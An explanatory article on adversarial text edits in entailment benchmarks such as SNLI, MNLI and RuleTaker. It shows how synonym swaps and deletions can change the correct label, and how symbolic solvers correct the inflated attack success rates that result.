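# Adversarial edits that change the correct answer in entailment tests, and how symbolic solvers catch them

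## Entailment tests, rule-based datasets and adversarial edits

An adversarial attack on a language model is a search for a small edit to the input that changes the model's answer. Researchers use such attacks to measure robustness, reasoning that a model that understands a text should still answer correctly after one word is swapped for a synonym. In many experiments, they judge the new answer against the correct answer for the original text. This is risky in entailment tests, because an edit to the premises can change which conclusions follow. If the text has a known logical form, a symbolic solver (a program that applies fixed rules of inference to formulas to determine whether a conclusion follows) can recompute the correct answer, so researchers can separate real errors from correct responses to a changed text.

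### Sentence pairs and their three labels

A text entails a statement when the statement follows from it. Natural language inference (NLI) is the field that tests computers on this relation. Each test item has a context (what the model must reason from), a query (the statement to judge) and a label (the correct answer). In the best-known datasets, the context is usually a single sentence, called the premise, and the query is called the hypothesis. The label takes one of three values. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) defines them as entailment, when the hypothesis follows from the premise; contradiction, when it conflicts with the premise; and neutral, when no clear logical relation holds between the two.

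In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford corpus known as SNLI by giving crowdworkers photo captions without the photos. For each caption, the workers wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example. "There are animals outdoors" follows from this caption, so the pair is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, but the caption mentions neither puppies nor a stick, so the pair is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the caption, because the same dogs cannot run and sit at once.

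A sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both refer to the same boat. Bowman and colleagues discuss this example, and they used photo captions for SNLI partly so that both sentences in a pair would describe the same scene. The labels are still human judgements. About 57,000 of the 570,000 pairs have five judgements each. At least three annotators agreed on 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed on 58%.

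Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced the other commonly used dataset, MultiNLI (MNLI), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its 433,000 pairs come from ten kinds of English, including telephone conversations, government reports and fiction. Williams and colleagues worded the labels more strictly. A hypothesis is entailed if it is necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true, contradictory if it is necessarily false or inappropriate, and neutral if neither applies.

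Models trained on these datasets now score high on them. Dikaios and colleagues list 86.7% on MNLI for the larger version of BERT, a language model from 2018, and 92.2% for the later T5. The best SNLI result in *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) is 94.7%. A single annotator's label matched SNLI's majority label only 89% of the time, so accuracy on the original examples can show little further improvement. This is one reason to test models on edited examples.

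### RuleTaker: labels by computation

RuleTaker, a dataset from *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), uses a program to decide what follows, whereas SNLI and MNLI rely on people. Clark and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could learn to apply rules written in English. They needed many small reasoning problems with answers they could be certain of, so they generated the logic first and then the English.

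The generator draws a random theory of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. A fact gives someone an attribute or relates two things, as in "the cat chases the dog". A rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion. A reasoning program applies the rules to the facts, adds each new conclusion to them, and repeats this until nothing new follows. The process always ends because the theory names only a handful of people, animals and attributes, and it yields every consequence of the theory with its proofs. Some consequences become queries labeled true, others are negated to make false queries, and further queries come from statements the program could not prove. Simple templates then turn the formulas into sentences such as "If someone is young and round then they are kind." Each English text therefore has an exact logical counterpart, so checking an answer does not require translating the text back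 into logic.

Each query also has a proof depth, the number of inference steps needed to reach the answer. At depth 0, the answer appears in the context as a fact. The hardest queries have depth 5.

The labels depend on two conventions. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever cannot be derived from the context is false. Under negation as failure, "not X" holds when X cannot be derived. Negation can make a theory contradict itself. If everyone who is not happy is smart, and everyone who is smart is happy, then a person who cannot be shown to be happy is smart, and therefore happy. Clark and colleagues kept only "stratified" theories, in which no negated condition depends on its own outcome through a loop of rules.

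Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, illustrate the dataset with a theory small enough to work through by hand. Its facts are that John and Mark are smart, that Alan is small and that Sarah is tall. It has four rules:

| Rule | In English | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tall people are nice. | tall(X) → nice(X) |
| 2 | If Mark is smart then John is tall. | smart(Mark) → tall(John) |
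| 3 | Small people are friendly. | small(X) → friendly(X) |
| 4 | Anyone who is not happy is smart. | not happy(X) → smart(X) |

The first query, "John is nice", is true. Mark is smart, so John is tall by rule 2 and therefore nice by rule 1. This proof takes two steps and uses three sentences of the context. None of the three can be dropped from it, so they form a minimal set of premises, or proof support. The theory also allows another proof. Nothing shows that Mark is happy, so rule 4 would make Mark smart even if the context didn't say so.

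"Sarah is not tall" is false, because the context states outright that Sarah is tall.

The third query, "Sarah is smart", is true, but only by negation as failure. No fact mentions Sarah's happiness and no rule has happiness as its conclusion, so "Sarah is happy" cannot be derived. "Sarah is not happy" therefore holds, and rule 4 makes Sarah smart. An ordinary reader might object, since the lack of any mention of someone's mood is poor evidence that they are unhappy. The closed-world assumption has a similar effect on a query such as "Alan is nice", which the theory neither supports nor contradicts. An SNLI annotator would call it neutral, but in RuleTaker, which has no such label, it is false.

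Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on these problems, and it answered 99% of unseen queries correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A version trained only on proofs of up to three steps still got 97.6% on problems that needed five. The result was striking at the time, but Clark and colleagues left open whether the model had learned to reason or had found shortcuts that work on this kind of data. Later researchers designed attacks to test this. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) describes the five-step limit of that generation of tests as shallow and reports failures on straight chains of more than ten steps. RuleTaker remains in use, for instance as one of fourteen reasoning benchmarks in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026).

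### How an attack chooses its edits

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack as a search for an edit that achieves a goal while satisfying constraints. The search starts from an example that the model under attack, called the victim, answers correctly. In a true/false or three-label task, the goal is usually to make the victim give any other answer. The constraints are meant to keep the edited text close to the original in meaning, grammar or spelling. The standard score is the raw success rate, which is the share of attacks after which the victim's answer differs from the original label.

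TextFooler, introduced by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacks a model using only the model's answers and confidence scores. It first deletes each word of the text in turn and ranks the words by how much each deletion lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer. Starting with the top-ranked word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that push a computed similarity score between the old and new sentences below a threshold. If any remaining candidates change the model's answer, it picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

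BERT's accuracy on the entailment dataset SNLI fell from 89.4% to 4.0% when 18.5% of the words were changed. The texts averaged eight words, so this meant changing one or two words in each.

HotFlip, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, does look inside the victim. A neural network in training has a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the correct answer, and the gradient of the loss shows how that number would respond to a slight change in each part of the input. HotFlip represents a swap of token *a* for token *b* as a step in the input space and estimates the resulting rise in the loss *J* as

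∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

HotFlip ranks every possible swap using a single forward and backward pass through the network. It was first applied to single characters. For whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the two words to be close together in a numerical representation of word meaning and to share a part of speech, and they left function words such as "the" unchanged. Under these conditions they found only 41 successful examples on a film-review dataset, 2% of the reviews that the attacked model had classified correctly.

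Gaskell and colleagues later ran a loose variant of HotFlip against RuleTaker models. This variant swaps in synonyms and finds the most damaging one by brute force, without gradients.

### A small edit and an unchanged label

None of these searches determines the correct answer to the edited text. Jin and colleagues set two formal conditions for a valid adversarial example: the victim model's answer must change, and the similarity score must stay above the threshold. They also want human readers to give the same answer as before, but they check this only afterwards, on a sample. During the search, the similarity score substitutes for that check. They report that the score is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences, which make up most of the text in entailment datasets.

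The habit of keeping the old label after an edit comes from image classification, where it is reasonable. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and showed that a network could be made to misclassify a photo by changing its pixels so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The paper assumed that a small perturbation cannot change what kind of object a picture shows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a reason based on precision. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards detail finer than 1/255 of the range from dark to light, so a change smaller than that should not affect the right answer. The example panda in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is still a panda after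 the edit, so a network that gives another answer is wrong.

Unlike small changes to an image, every change to a text is visible to a reader, and replacing one word can alter the meaning of a whole document, as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. For this reason, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, gave up on meaning-preserving edits. They left the original paragraph intact and appended a distracting sentence, which crowdworkers had checked for compatibility with the correct answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie", after which the model ought to answer differently. Most attacks on text nevertheless kept the image researchers' rule, but required edits to be similar in meaning rather than invisible. Morris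 and colleagues partly defend this approach, since the correct answer usually stays the same as long as the meaning does. The approach depends on the quality of the synonyms, and a replacement word can be close enough to preserve the correct answer for a film review but not for a deduction.

When a model's answer changes after an edit, either the model was fooled or the correct answer changed. Alzantot and colleagues took the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis that a runner wants to head for that line, and replaced "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis. The victim model's answer went from entailment to contradiction, which is wrong on any reading because a runner in purple could be a racer. Jin and colleagues discuss a premise about a kid in a red hat who is running, which entails the hypothesis "a kid is running". If "kid" is replaced with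 "girl" in the hypothesis, the sensible label becomes neutral, as they acknowledge, since the kid may be a boy. A model that now answers "neutral" is right, yet the raw attack success rate includes both cases.

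## When an edit changes what follows from the context

Replacing "kid" with "girl" in a hypothesis changed the correct label because the premise left open whether the kid was a girl. Edits to the context can also be label-flipping edits, which change the correct label, but elementary logic limits which changes are possible. The analysis is simplest when an edit adds or deletes whole sentences, because we can then calculate how likely the label is to change. It also applies to word swaps in ordinary premises, where using a broader word is much like deleting a sentence and using a narrower word is much like adding one. In both cases, a negation can reverse the edit's effect.

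### Proof support and deleted sentences

A proof support for a query is a set of context sentences that together entail the query, but no longer do if any one is removed. In the small theory about John, Mark, Alan and Sarah, "John is nice" has the three-sentence support that starts from "Mark is smart". A query can have several supports, which can overlap.

In classical logic, a conclusion follows from a set of premises when it is true in every situation where all the premises are true. Adding a premise can rule out some of those situations but cannot add new ones, so the conclusion still follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls this property monotony: if φ follows from Γ, then φ also follows from Γ ∪ Γ′, for any set of premises Γ′.

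Insertion can therefore only add conclusions, and deletion can only remove them. A query that follows from the context still follows after a deletion exactly when at least one of its supports remains whole. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels a query true if the context entails it, false if the context entails its negation, and unknown otherwise. As long as the context does not contradict itself, deleting sentences can change true or false to unknown, but it cannot change true to false or alter an unknown label.

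The same edit can flip the label of one query and leave another unchanged. Deleting "Alan is small" from the theory removes the conclusion that Alan is friendly, but doesn't affect whether John is nice.

The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) removed one rule from problems that BERT and two small language models had answered perfectly. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the rule was redundant, meaning the remaining rules still contained a proof. When the rule was essential, accuracy fell to 29.5% for BERT and 25% for the other two.

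### How often a random deletion breaks a proof

Suppose that a context has N sentences, that a query has a single proof support of L sentences, and that someone deletes k sentences at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a. There are C(N, k) possible deletions. The proof survives only if all k deleted sentences come from the N − L sentences outside the support, and there are C(N−L, k) ways for that to happen. The chance of breaking the proof is therefore

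1 − C(N−L, k) / C(N, k).

With 16 sentences, a support of three and three deletions, there are C(16, 3) = 560 ways to choose the deletions, of which C(13, 3) = 286 miss the support. The other 274 break the proof, so the chance of breaking it is about 49%. For a single deletion, the formula reduces to L/N = 3/16, or about 19%.

These values are realistic for RuleTaker. Clark and colleagues report that a provable query typically depends on 1 to 6 of the 15 to 20 sentences in its theory, and Gaskell and colleagues let their own attack delete at most three sentences. For a context of 16 sentences, the chances are:

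| Size of the support | One deletion | Two deletions | Three deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| 3 | 19% | 35% | 49% |
| 6 | 38% | 63% | 79% |

Queries that need longer proofs are therefore more fragile. They are also the ones researchers would most like to use in a test of reasoning.

Clark and colleagues took the 5,904 provable test queries whose theories contain no negation and deleted each context sentence in turn, producing 113,978 edited contexts. In 20,746 of them, or 18%, the deleted sentence was "critical", meaning that every proof of the query used it. The average theory had about 19 sentences, of which 3.5 were critical, so a support of about three sentences is reasonably representative of the dataset. These counts don't test the formula, which is exact for one deletion. In a theory of 19 sentences, three random deletions break a support of three 42% of the time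 and a support of four 53% of the time.

The percentages apply only to queries whose answer depends on a proof. If no rule contains a negation, deleting sentences cannot create a proof, so a statement that was false for lack of a proof stays false. About three-fifths of the roughly 10,000 queries in the part of the test set that Clark and colleagues used had a proof that deletions could break.

However, attacks do not choose their targets at random. TextFooler, for example, starts with the words that most affect the victim model's confidence. If the victim reasons well, those words should lie in the proof support. Clark and colleagues found that 98% of the sentences whose removal changed their model's answer from true to false were critical. A search guided by changes in the victim's output will therefore tend to edit the sentences on which the correct answer depends, so the figure for random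 edits is probably too low for such an attack.

Further proofs lower the risk, because the deletion must then hit every support. For two supports of sizes L₁ and L₂ that together contain U different sentences, the chance that neither survives is

1 − [C(N−L₁, k) + C(N−L₂, k) − C(N−U, k)] / C(N, k).

The last term corrects for deletions that miss both supports, which the first two terms count twice. With 16 sentences, three deletions and supports of three sentences each, the chance of breaking a single support is 49%. The chance of breaking both is 19% if they share no sentences, 27% if they share one, and 37% if they share two. A single deletion cannot break both supports if they share no sentences, but has a 1 in 16 chance of doing so if they share one.

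Proofs of the same query often overlap. *multiPRover* (Saha, Yadav and Bansal, 2021) reports that at most 13% of the examples in the RuleTaker datasets have more than one proof. Among the examples with four proofs, about 75% have at least one sentence and one link between sentences that appear in all four. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) mentions queries with more than 3,000 proofs. Even then, a single deletion can break every proof if they all use the same fact, which is possible because they are all built from a theory of at most 25 sentences.

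### Deletion and insertion under negation as failure

RuleTaker is non-monotonic because its answers depend partly on what the context leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the closed-world assumption with a travel agent who searches a database for direct flights from Oshkosh to Minsk, finds none and tells the client that none exist. If someone adds such a flight to the database, the agent must withdraw that conclusion, whereas in classical logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

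In RuleTaker, deleting a sentence from the context can also make a negated query true, even if no rule contains a negation. For example, "Sarah is not tall" is false while the context includes "Sarah is tall", and becomes true once an edit deletes that sentence.

When a rule has a negated condition, the same effect can occur with positive queries. Suppose a context contains the fact "Sarah is happy" and the rule "Anyone who is not happy is smart". The query "Sarah is smart" is false, since the rule does not apply to Sarah and nothing else makes her smart. If an edit deletes "Sarah is happy", that fact can no longer be derived, so the rule applies and "Sarah is smart" becomes true. Clark and colleagues left theories with negation out of their deletion experiment because removing a sentence from such a theory can make a fact true.

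With a second negation, deleting a fact can again remove a conclusion. Suppose the context also contains the rule "Anyone who is not smart is quiet". While Sarah is happy, nothing makes her smart, so she is quiet. Deleting "Sarah is happy" makes her smart, and it no longer follows that she is quiet. In general, if a sentence affects the query through an even number of negated conditions, deleting it can only remove the query from the conclusions. If the number is odd, deleting it can only add the query. If the sentence affects the query by routes of both kinds, deleting it can have either effect.

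This example also shows that a proof support gives less protection here than in classical logic. The rule "Anyone who is not smart is quiet" is a complete support for the conclusion that Sarah is quiet, because when the context contains only that rule, nothing proves that she is smart. Yet if "Sarah is happy", which is outside that support, is deleted, the conclusion no longer follows. Programs that write out RuleTaker proofs have to record this dependence on missing information. *PRover* (2020) adds a special node to the proof for a statement that the rules fail to prove, and Tafjord and colleagues treat the negation of that statement as a starting point of the proof. Neither corresponds to a sentence in the context. The deletion formula is therefore reliable only for theories without negated conditions, because in other theories the label can change even if the edit leaves the support intact.

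A word swap is a deletion followed by an insertion. Suppose a solver treats the new word as a new attribute, which is debatable when the word is a synonym. If an attack changes "Bob is big" to "Bob is large" and no rule mentions "large", the solver can't derive anything further from the new sentence, so queries about the old attributes get the same answers as if "Bob is big" had been deleted. In a theory without negation, the deletion formula then also gives the risk from swapping words in k randomly chosen facts.

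The result differs if the swap is inside a negated condition. Changing "Anyone who is not happy is smart" to "Anyone who is not cheerful is smart" makes the rule apply to everybody, because no sentence describes anyone as cheerful. Sarah is then smart even if the context states that she is happy.

### Checking the "Mark is intelligent" example

Gaskell and colleagues use their small theory to show how an ordinary synonym attack goes wrong. The attack might change "Mark is smart" to "Mark is intelligent", and they write that the query "John is nice" then no longer follows. This sounds right, since John is tall only if Mark is smart. But the full theory also contains rule 4, "Anyone who is not happy is smart", and with that rule the query still holds:

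1. No fact calls Mark happy, and no rule has happiness as its conclusion, so "Mark is happy" cannot be derived.
2. "Mark is not happy" therefore holds by negation as failure.
3. Mark is smart by rule 4.
4. John is tall by rule 2, "If Mark is smart then John is tall".
5. John is nice by rule 1, "Tall people are nice".

The edit removes none of the theory's conclusions, because the original sentence, "Mark is smart", was redundant. Before and after the edit, all four people are smart, John and Sarah are tall and nice, and Alan is small and friendly. The only difference is the added statement that Mark is intelligent.

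If an edit also removes rule 4, the answer flips as Gaskell and colleagues describe. Mark can no longer be proved smart, so John can't be proved tall, and "John is nice" is false under the closed-world assumption. Keeping rule 4 and adding the fact "Mark is happy" has the same result. Whether the synonym swap changes the answer therefore depends on sentences outside the obvious three-sentence proof, which someone checking only that proof would have no reason to read.

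Rule 4 also gives "John is nice" a second support, in which it replaces "Mark is smart". Both supports use rules 1 and 2, so deleting one of the theory's eight sentences at random breaks the query 25% of the time, compared with 37.5% if the first support were the only one. With three random deletions, the chance is 71% instead of 82%.

One could defend the original claim by rejecting rule 4. Datalog, the rule language RuleTaker is based on, forbids rules whose negated condition contains a free variable such as "anyone". Tafjord and colleagues explain that applying such a rule requires knowing whom "anyone" covers, which depends on the whole theory. They found such rules in some of the original RuleTaker theories and generated a corrected dataset without them. Rule 4 would not occur in that dataset, and the swap would make "John is nice" false.

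Tafjord and colleagues also produced an open-world version, in which "not happy" must be proved, not assumed. The swap would change "John is nice" from true to unknown in that version. But Gaskell and colleagues mark "Sarah is smart" as true, which requires both rule 4 and negation as failure. The labels printed with the theory and the claim about Mark cannot all be correct under the same conventions.

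The slip does not affect the experiments of Gaskell and colleagues, because a solver computed the labels there. It is still instructive because it occurred in a theory of only eight sentences, in a discussion of this kind of mistake. A person can confirm by eye that a conclusion follows by finding one proof, but confirming that it no longer follows requires ruling out every proof, including those that start from something the context does not mention. Human judgement is therefore a weak basis for deciding that a conclusion no longer follows, even in tiny theories.

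### Broader and narrower words in ordinary sentences

In SNLI and MNLI, an attack on the premise usually changes only one word. The new premise is weaker than the old one if the old one entails it but not vice versa, and stronger if the reverse is true. "An animal barked" is weaker than "A dog barked", and "A poodle barked" is stronger. Deleting a sentence from a longer context also weakens it, because the full context entails the shortened one.

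Adding or removing a description has a similar effect. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) gives the example of "person with a red hat", which covers fewer people than "person". Its researchers had 559 test items labeled "yes" but only 104 labeled "unknown". To add more "unknown" items, they used the fact that replacing an expression with a more general one preserves entailment, while replacing it with a more specific one may not. *NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023), which presents an attack based on the logic of everyday language, likewise inserts or deletes adjectives, adverbs and prepositional phrases to make a statement more or less specific.

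Negation reverses how broadening or narrowing a word affects the strength of a sentence. Replacing "dog" with the narrower "poodle" weakens "No dog barked", because if no dog barked, then no poodle barked. Replacing "dog" with the broader "animal" strengthens it, because "No animal barked" also excludes barking foxes and seals. An attack that replaces "dog" with "animal" can therefore strengthen this premise while weakening another, such as "A dog barked".

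Linguists describe this in terms of monotone quantifiers, where a quantifier is a word such as "many", "few" or "no". *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) treats a quantifier as a relation between two sets, here the set A of dogs and the set B of things that barked. The paper defines a quantifier as upward monotone if, whenever it holds of A and B, it also holds of A and any larger set that includes B. A quantifier is downward monotone if, whenever it holds of A and B, it also holds of A and any smaller set inside B. "Many" is upward monotone and "few" is downward monotone.

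The same test applies to A. "No" requires that A and B share no members, and shrinking either set cannot create a shared member, so "no" is downward monotone in both positions. "Every" requires that all of A lies inside B, which stays true if B grows or A shrinks. "Every dog barked" therefore becomes weaker if "barked" changes to "made a noise", but stronger if "dog" changes to "animal".

Some expressions have no fixed direction, so replacing a word with a broader or narrower one makes the premise neither weaker nor stronger. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) uses "at least 6 or at most 2" as an example. If two dogs barked and two others growled, "At least 6 or at most 2 dogs barked" is true, but changing "barked" to "made a noise" makes it false, because four dogs made a noise. If six dogs barked but only four barked loudly, the original sentence is true, but narrowing "barked" to "barked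 loudly" makes it false.

The direction also reverses in the condition of a rule. "Small, young people are friendly" is a weaker rule than "Small people are friendly" because its narrower condition covers fewer people.

A typical synonym attack checks that the new word has a matching part of speech and a high similarity score. Neither check shows whether the new word is broader or narrower than the original, or whether it appears under a negation.

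### Which labels can change

Once the direction of an edit is known, it limits the possible new labels. The following table assumes that both the old and the new premise are satisfiable, meaning that each is true in at least one possible situation. (A contradictory premise entails everything and needs separate treatment.)

| Original label | After weakening the premise | After strengthening the premise |
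|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment or neutral | Entailment |
| Contradiction | Contradiction or neutral | Contradiction |
| Neutral | Neutral | Entailment, contradiction or neutral |

The label is entailment if the hypothesis is true in every situation where the premise is true, contradiction if it is true in none of them, and neutral if it is true in some and false in others.

Weakening the premise keeps every situation in which it was true and may add more. A neutral label stays neutral, because the situations still include one where the hypothesis is true and one where it is false. If the label was entailment, the hypothesis is still true in at least one situation, so the new label can't be contradiction. It is neutral if the hypothesis is false in any added situation, and otherwise it is still entailment. Similarly, a contradiction label changes to neutral if the hypothesis is true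 in any added situation, and otherwise stays the same.

Strengthening the premise removes some of the situations in which it is true and adds none. A hypothesis that was true in all of them is true in all that remain, and one that was true in none is still true in none, so entailment and contradiction cannot change. A neutral pair can become entailment or contradiction, or stay neutral, depending on which situations are left. For example, the premise "Mia's pet is a mammal" is neutral towards the hypothesis "Mia's pet is a dog". Narrowing "mammal" to "poodle" produces entailment, narrowing it to "cat" produces contradiction, and narrowing it to "brown mammal" leaves the pair neutral.

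Three of the six cells contain only one label, so an attack can keep the old label in those cases without checking the sentences again. The other three cases need that check. The table also shows that no weakening or strengthening can turn entailment directly into contradiction. That requires a premise that is neither weaker nor stronger, such as "Mia's pet is a cat" in place of "Mia's pet is a dog". A similarity score may not prevent such a swap, because words for incompatible things often appear in similar sentences.

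Edits to the hypothesis follow different rules, which are easy to get slightly wrong. Zheng and Zhu infer the new label from the relation between the old and new hypotheses, which works for most of their cases. For instance, if the premise entails the old hypothesis and the old hypothesis entails the new one, then the premise also entails the new one.

To turn entailment into neutral, however, Zheng and Zhu require only that the old hypothesis neither entail nor contradict the new one. Take the premise "A poodle barked" and the hypothesis "An animal barked". Changing the hypothesis to "A dog barked" meets their condition, but the premise still entails it. Their rule for keeping a neutral pair neutral, which is to choose a new hypothesis that entails the old one, can also fail. "The car is not red" is neutral towards "The car is dark" but contradicts "The car is dark red". Both rules compare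 only the two hypotheses, so they miss relevant information in the premise. Zheng and Zhu do avoid building entailment or contradiction from neutral pairs because, they say, two sentences can be neutral in many ways.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of a premise edit that changes the correct label. Given the premise "My car has four wheels", a language model answers that "I own a car" follows, which is correct if "my" implies ownership. They then replace "car" with "vehicle" in the premise only. The conclusion no longer follows, because a four-wheeled vehicle could be a quadricycle or an all-terrain vehicle, and the model correctly changes its answer to "unknown". An attack method that kept the old label would count this correct answer as a successful attack.

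In the table, this is a weakened premise that turns entailment into neutral. The same swap doesn't change the answer if the conclusion is "I own something with four wheels", which follows from both versions. It also doesn't change the answer in a negated premise, since "I own no car" and the stronger "I own no vehicle" both entail "I own no sports car".

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, provide some evidence of how easily a small change to a context flips a label. They took reasoning problems translated into formulas, changed one logical operator at a time, and used a solver to compute the new answer. A language model then rewrote the affected sentence to match the new formula. In FOLIO, a dataset of first-order logic problems, the edits included changing "or" to "and" and removing "not". In Logical Deduction, whose puzzles constrain the order of several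 objects, they included swapping "less than" and "greater than".

Thatikonda and colleagues kept 118 single edits in FOLIO, of which 50 (42%) changed the correct answer, and 280 in Logical Deduction, of which 157 (56%) did. These shares do not estimate how often a random edit would change the answer, because the program searched for both edits that change it and edits that don't, and dropped those it could not turn back into usable text. In a third dataset, AR-LSAT, only 22 problems had an edit that changed the answer, too few for the researchers to analyze.

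Their examples also show why the type of edit alone does not determine the label. Changing "or" to "and" strengthens a plain statement, but in the condition of a rule it weakens the rule, which then applies to fewer cases. In one of their Logical Deduction puzzles, even reversing the order of pears and kiwis from "greater than" to "less than" does not change the correct answer.

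## How invalid edits inflate attack success rates

An attack on an example that the victim first answered correctly has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the edit flips the correct label and whether the victim changes its answer. The following table shows an invented case with true/false labels and 1,000 such examples:

| | Victim changes its answer | Victim keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
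| **Correct label stays the same** | Error: *a* = 80 | Correct: *d* = 150 |
| **Correct label flips** | Correct: *b* = 740 | Error: *c* = 30 |

The victim model makes 110 real errors. In 80 cases it changes an answer that was still right, and in 30 it keeps an answer that the edit made wrong. In another 740 cases, the edit changes the correct label and the model correctly changes its answer to match. These attacks are invalid, but scoring against the original labels counts them as successes.

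With *n* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* for the total number of attacks, the success rates are:

- Raw: (*a* + *b*) / *n* = 820/1,000 = 82%
- Filtered, as a share of all attacks: *a* / *n* = 80/1,000 = 8%
- Filtered, as a share of valid attacks: *a* / (*a* + *d*) = 80/230 = 35%
- Relabeled: (*a* + *c*) / *n* = 110/1,000 = 11%

The raw rate exceeds the relabeled rate by (*b* − *c*) / *n*, here 71 percentage points. The raw rate can rise when the victim improves. If the victim also answered the 30 cases in cell *c* correctly, the relabeled rate would fall from 11% to 8%, but the raw rate would rise from 82% to 85%. A perfect reasoner would have a relabeled rate of zero and a raw rate of 77%, the share of edits that flip the label.

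Real attacks can produce gaps of this size. On RuleTaker, Gaskell and colleagues measured raw success rates of 81% and 84% for two synonym attacks. These rates fell to 22% and 10% once a solver had corrected the labels.

With three labels, some answers in cell *b* are errors too. If an edit changes the correct label from entailment to neutral and the victim model switches to contradiction, its answer is wrong under both labels. The relabeled rate therefore has to count every answer that differs from the new label.

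### The choice of denominator

The filtered rates of 8% and 35% describe the same 80 errors. The first measures how often the attack produces a valid success, and the second measures how often the victim model fails when the edit is valid. A reader who sees only a filtered success rate of 35% can't tell whether the attack often produces valid successes or whether most of its edits were discarded.

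The reported success rate also depends on how examples that the victim model got wrong before the attack are counted. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to a software library for running attacks, describes a test on 200 film reviews. The victim misclassified 43 of them before the attack, and the attack succeeded on 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, divide successes by the size of the whole test set, which would give 64%. *TextDecepter* (2020) calls the drop in accuracy the "attack success rate". In the TextAttack test, accuracy drops from 78.5% to 14.5%, which is also 64 points.

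If every wrong answer after the attack counted as a success, the rate would be 171 out of 200, or 85.5%, even though the attack did not cause 43 of those errors. *SoK* (2024) warns that success rates can overstate how well an attack works on a model that already performs poorly, and proposes comparing them with the error rate on unedited inputs.

*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this confusion by using one denominator for both the raw and the filtered rate. The study tested fact-checking models on false claims from the FEVER dataset, each paired with evidence that refutes it. Language models rewrote the claims (the query) but not the evidence (the context). A rewrite was valid only if the original false claim could still be recovered from it. One invalid rewrite changed the claimed date of the film *Reign Over Me* from 2010 to 2007, the year given in the evidence. The fact-checker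 stopped rejecting the claim, which the raw rate counts as a success.

In the worst case, the language model Mistral-7B rewrote claims by leaving out or weakening details, which changed one fact-checker's answer on 294 of 375 claims, a raw success rate of 78.4%. Only one of the 294 rewrites passed an automatic validity check, so the filtered rate was 0.27%. The check makes mistakes, but in a comparison with human judges on 400 rewrites, it rejected only about 6% of those the judges had accepted, far too few to explain the drop from 294 to one.

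Filtering also changed which attacker looked stronger. For one style of complex rewriting, it lowered Mistral-7B's success rate against a BERT-based fact-checker from 90% to 15%, but GPT-4.1's only from 57% to 52%. A similarity threshold was a poor substitute for the validity check. When GPT-4.1 left out details, its raw success rate against the other fact-checker was 41.1%. Discarding rewrites that scored as too different from the original lowered this only to 40.3%, while the validity check lowered it to 2.1%.

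Cen and colleagues then took 40 invalid successes and had GPT-4.1 restore the original claim with as few changes as possible. All 40 repaired versions passed the validity check, but only nine still fooled the fact-checker. Most of these attacks had evidently worked because they changed the claim.

### How a search selects label-flipping edits

The attackers in *AtomEval* got no feedback from the fact-checkers, but most attacks use feedback from the victim model and keep trying edits until its answer changes. This inflates success rates further, because an edit that changes the correct answer reliably changes a good model's answer.

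Suppose each candidate edit has an independent 5% chance of changing the correct label. A single random edit would then appear to fool a perfect reasoner 5% of the time. A search that tries up to 20 candidates would appear to do so with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and all of its successes would be invalid.

Now suppose the victim responds correctly to every flipped label but wrongly changes its answer on 1% of candidates. The raw success rate becomes 1 − 0.94²⁰, or 71%. Five out of six successes are invalid, although only 5% of candidates change the label. As the victim's real errors become rarer, the invalid share of successes approaches 100%.

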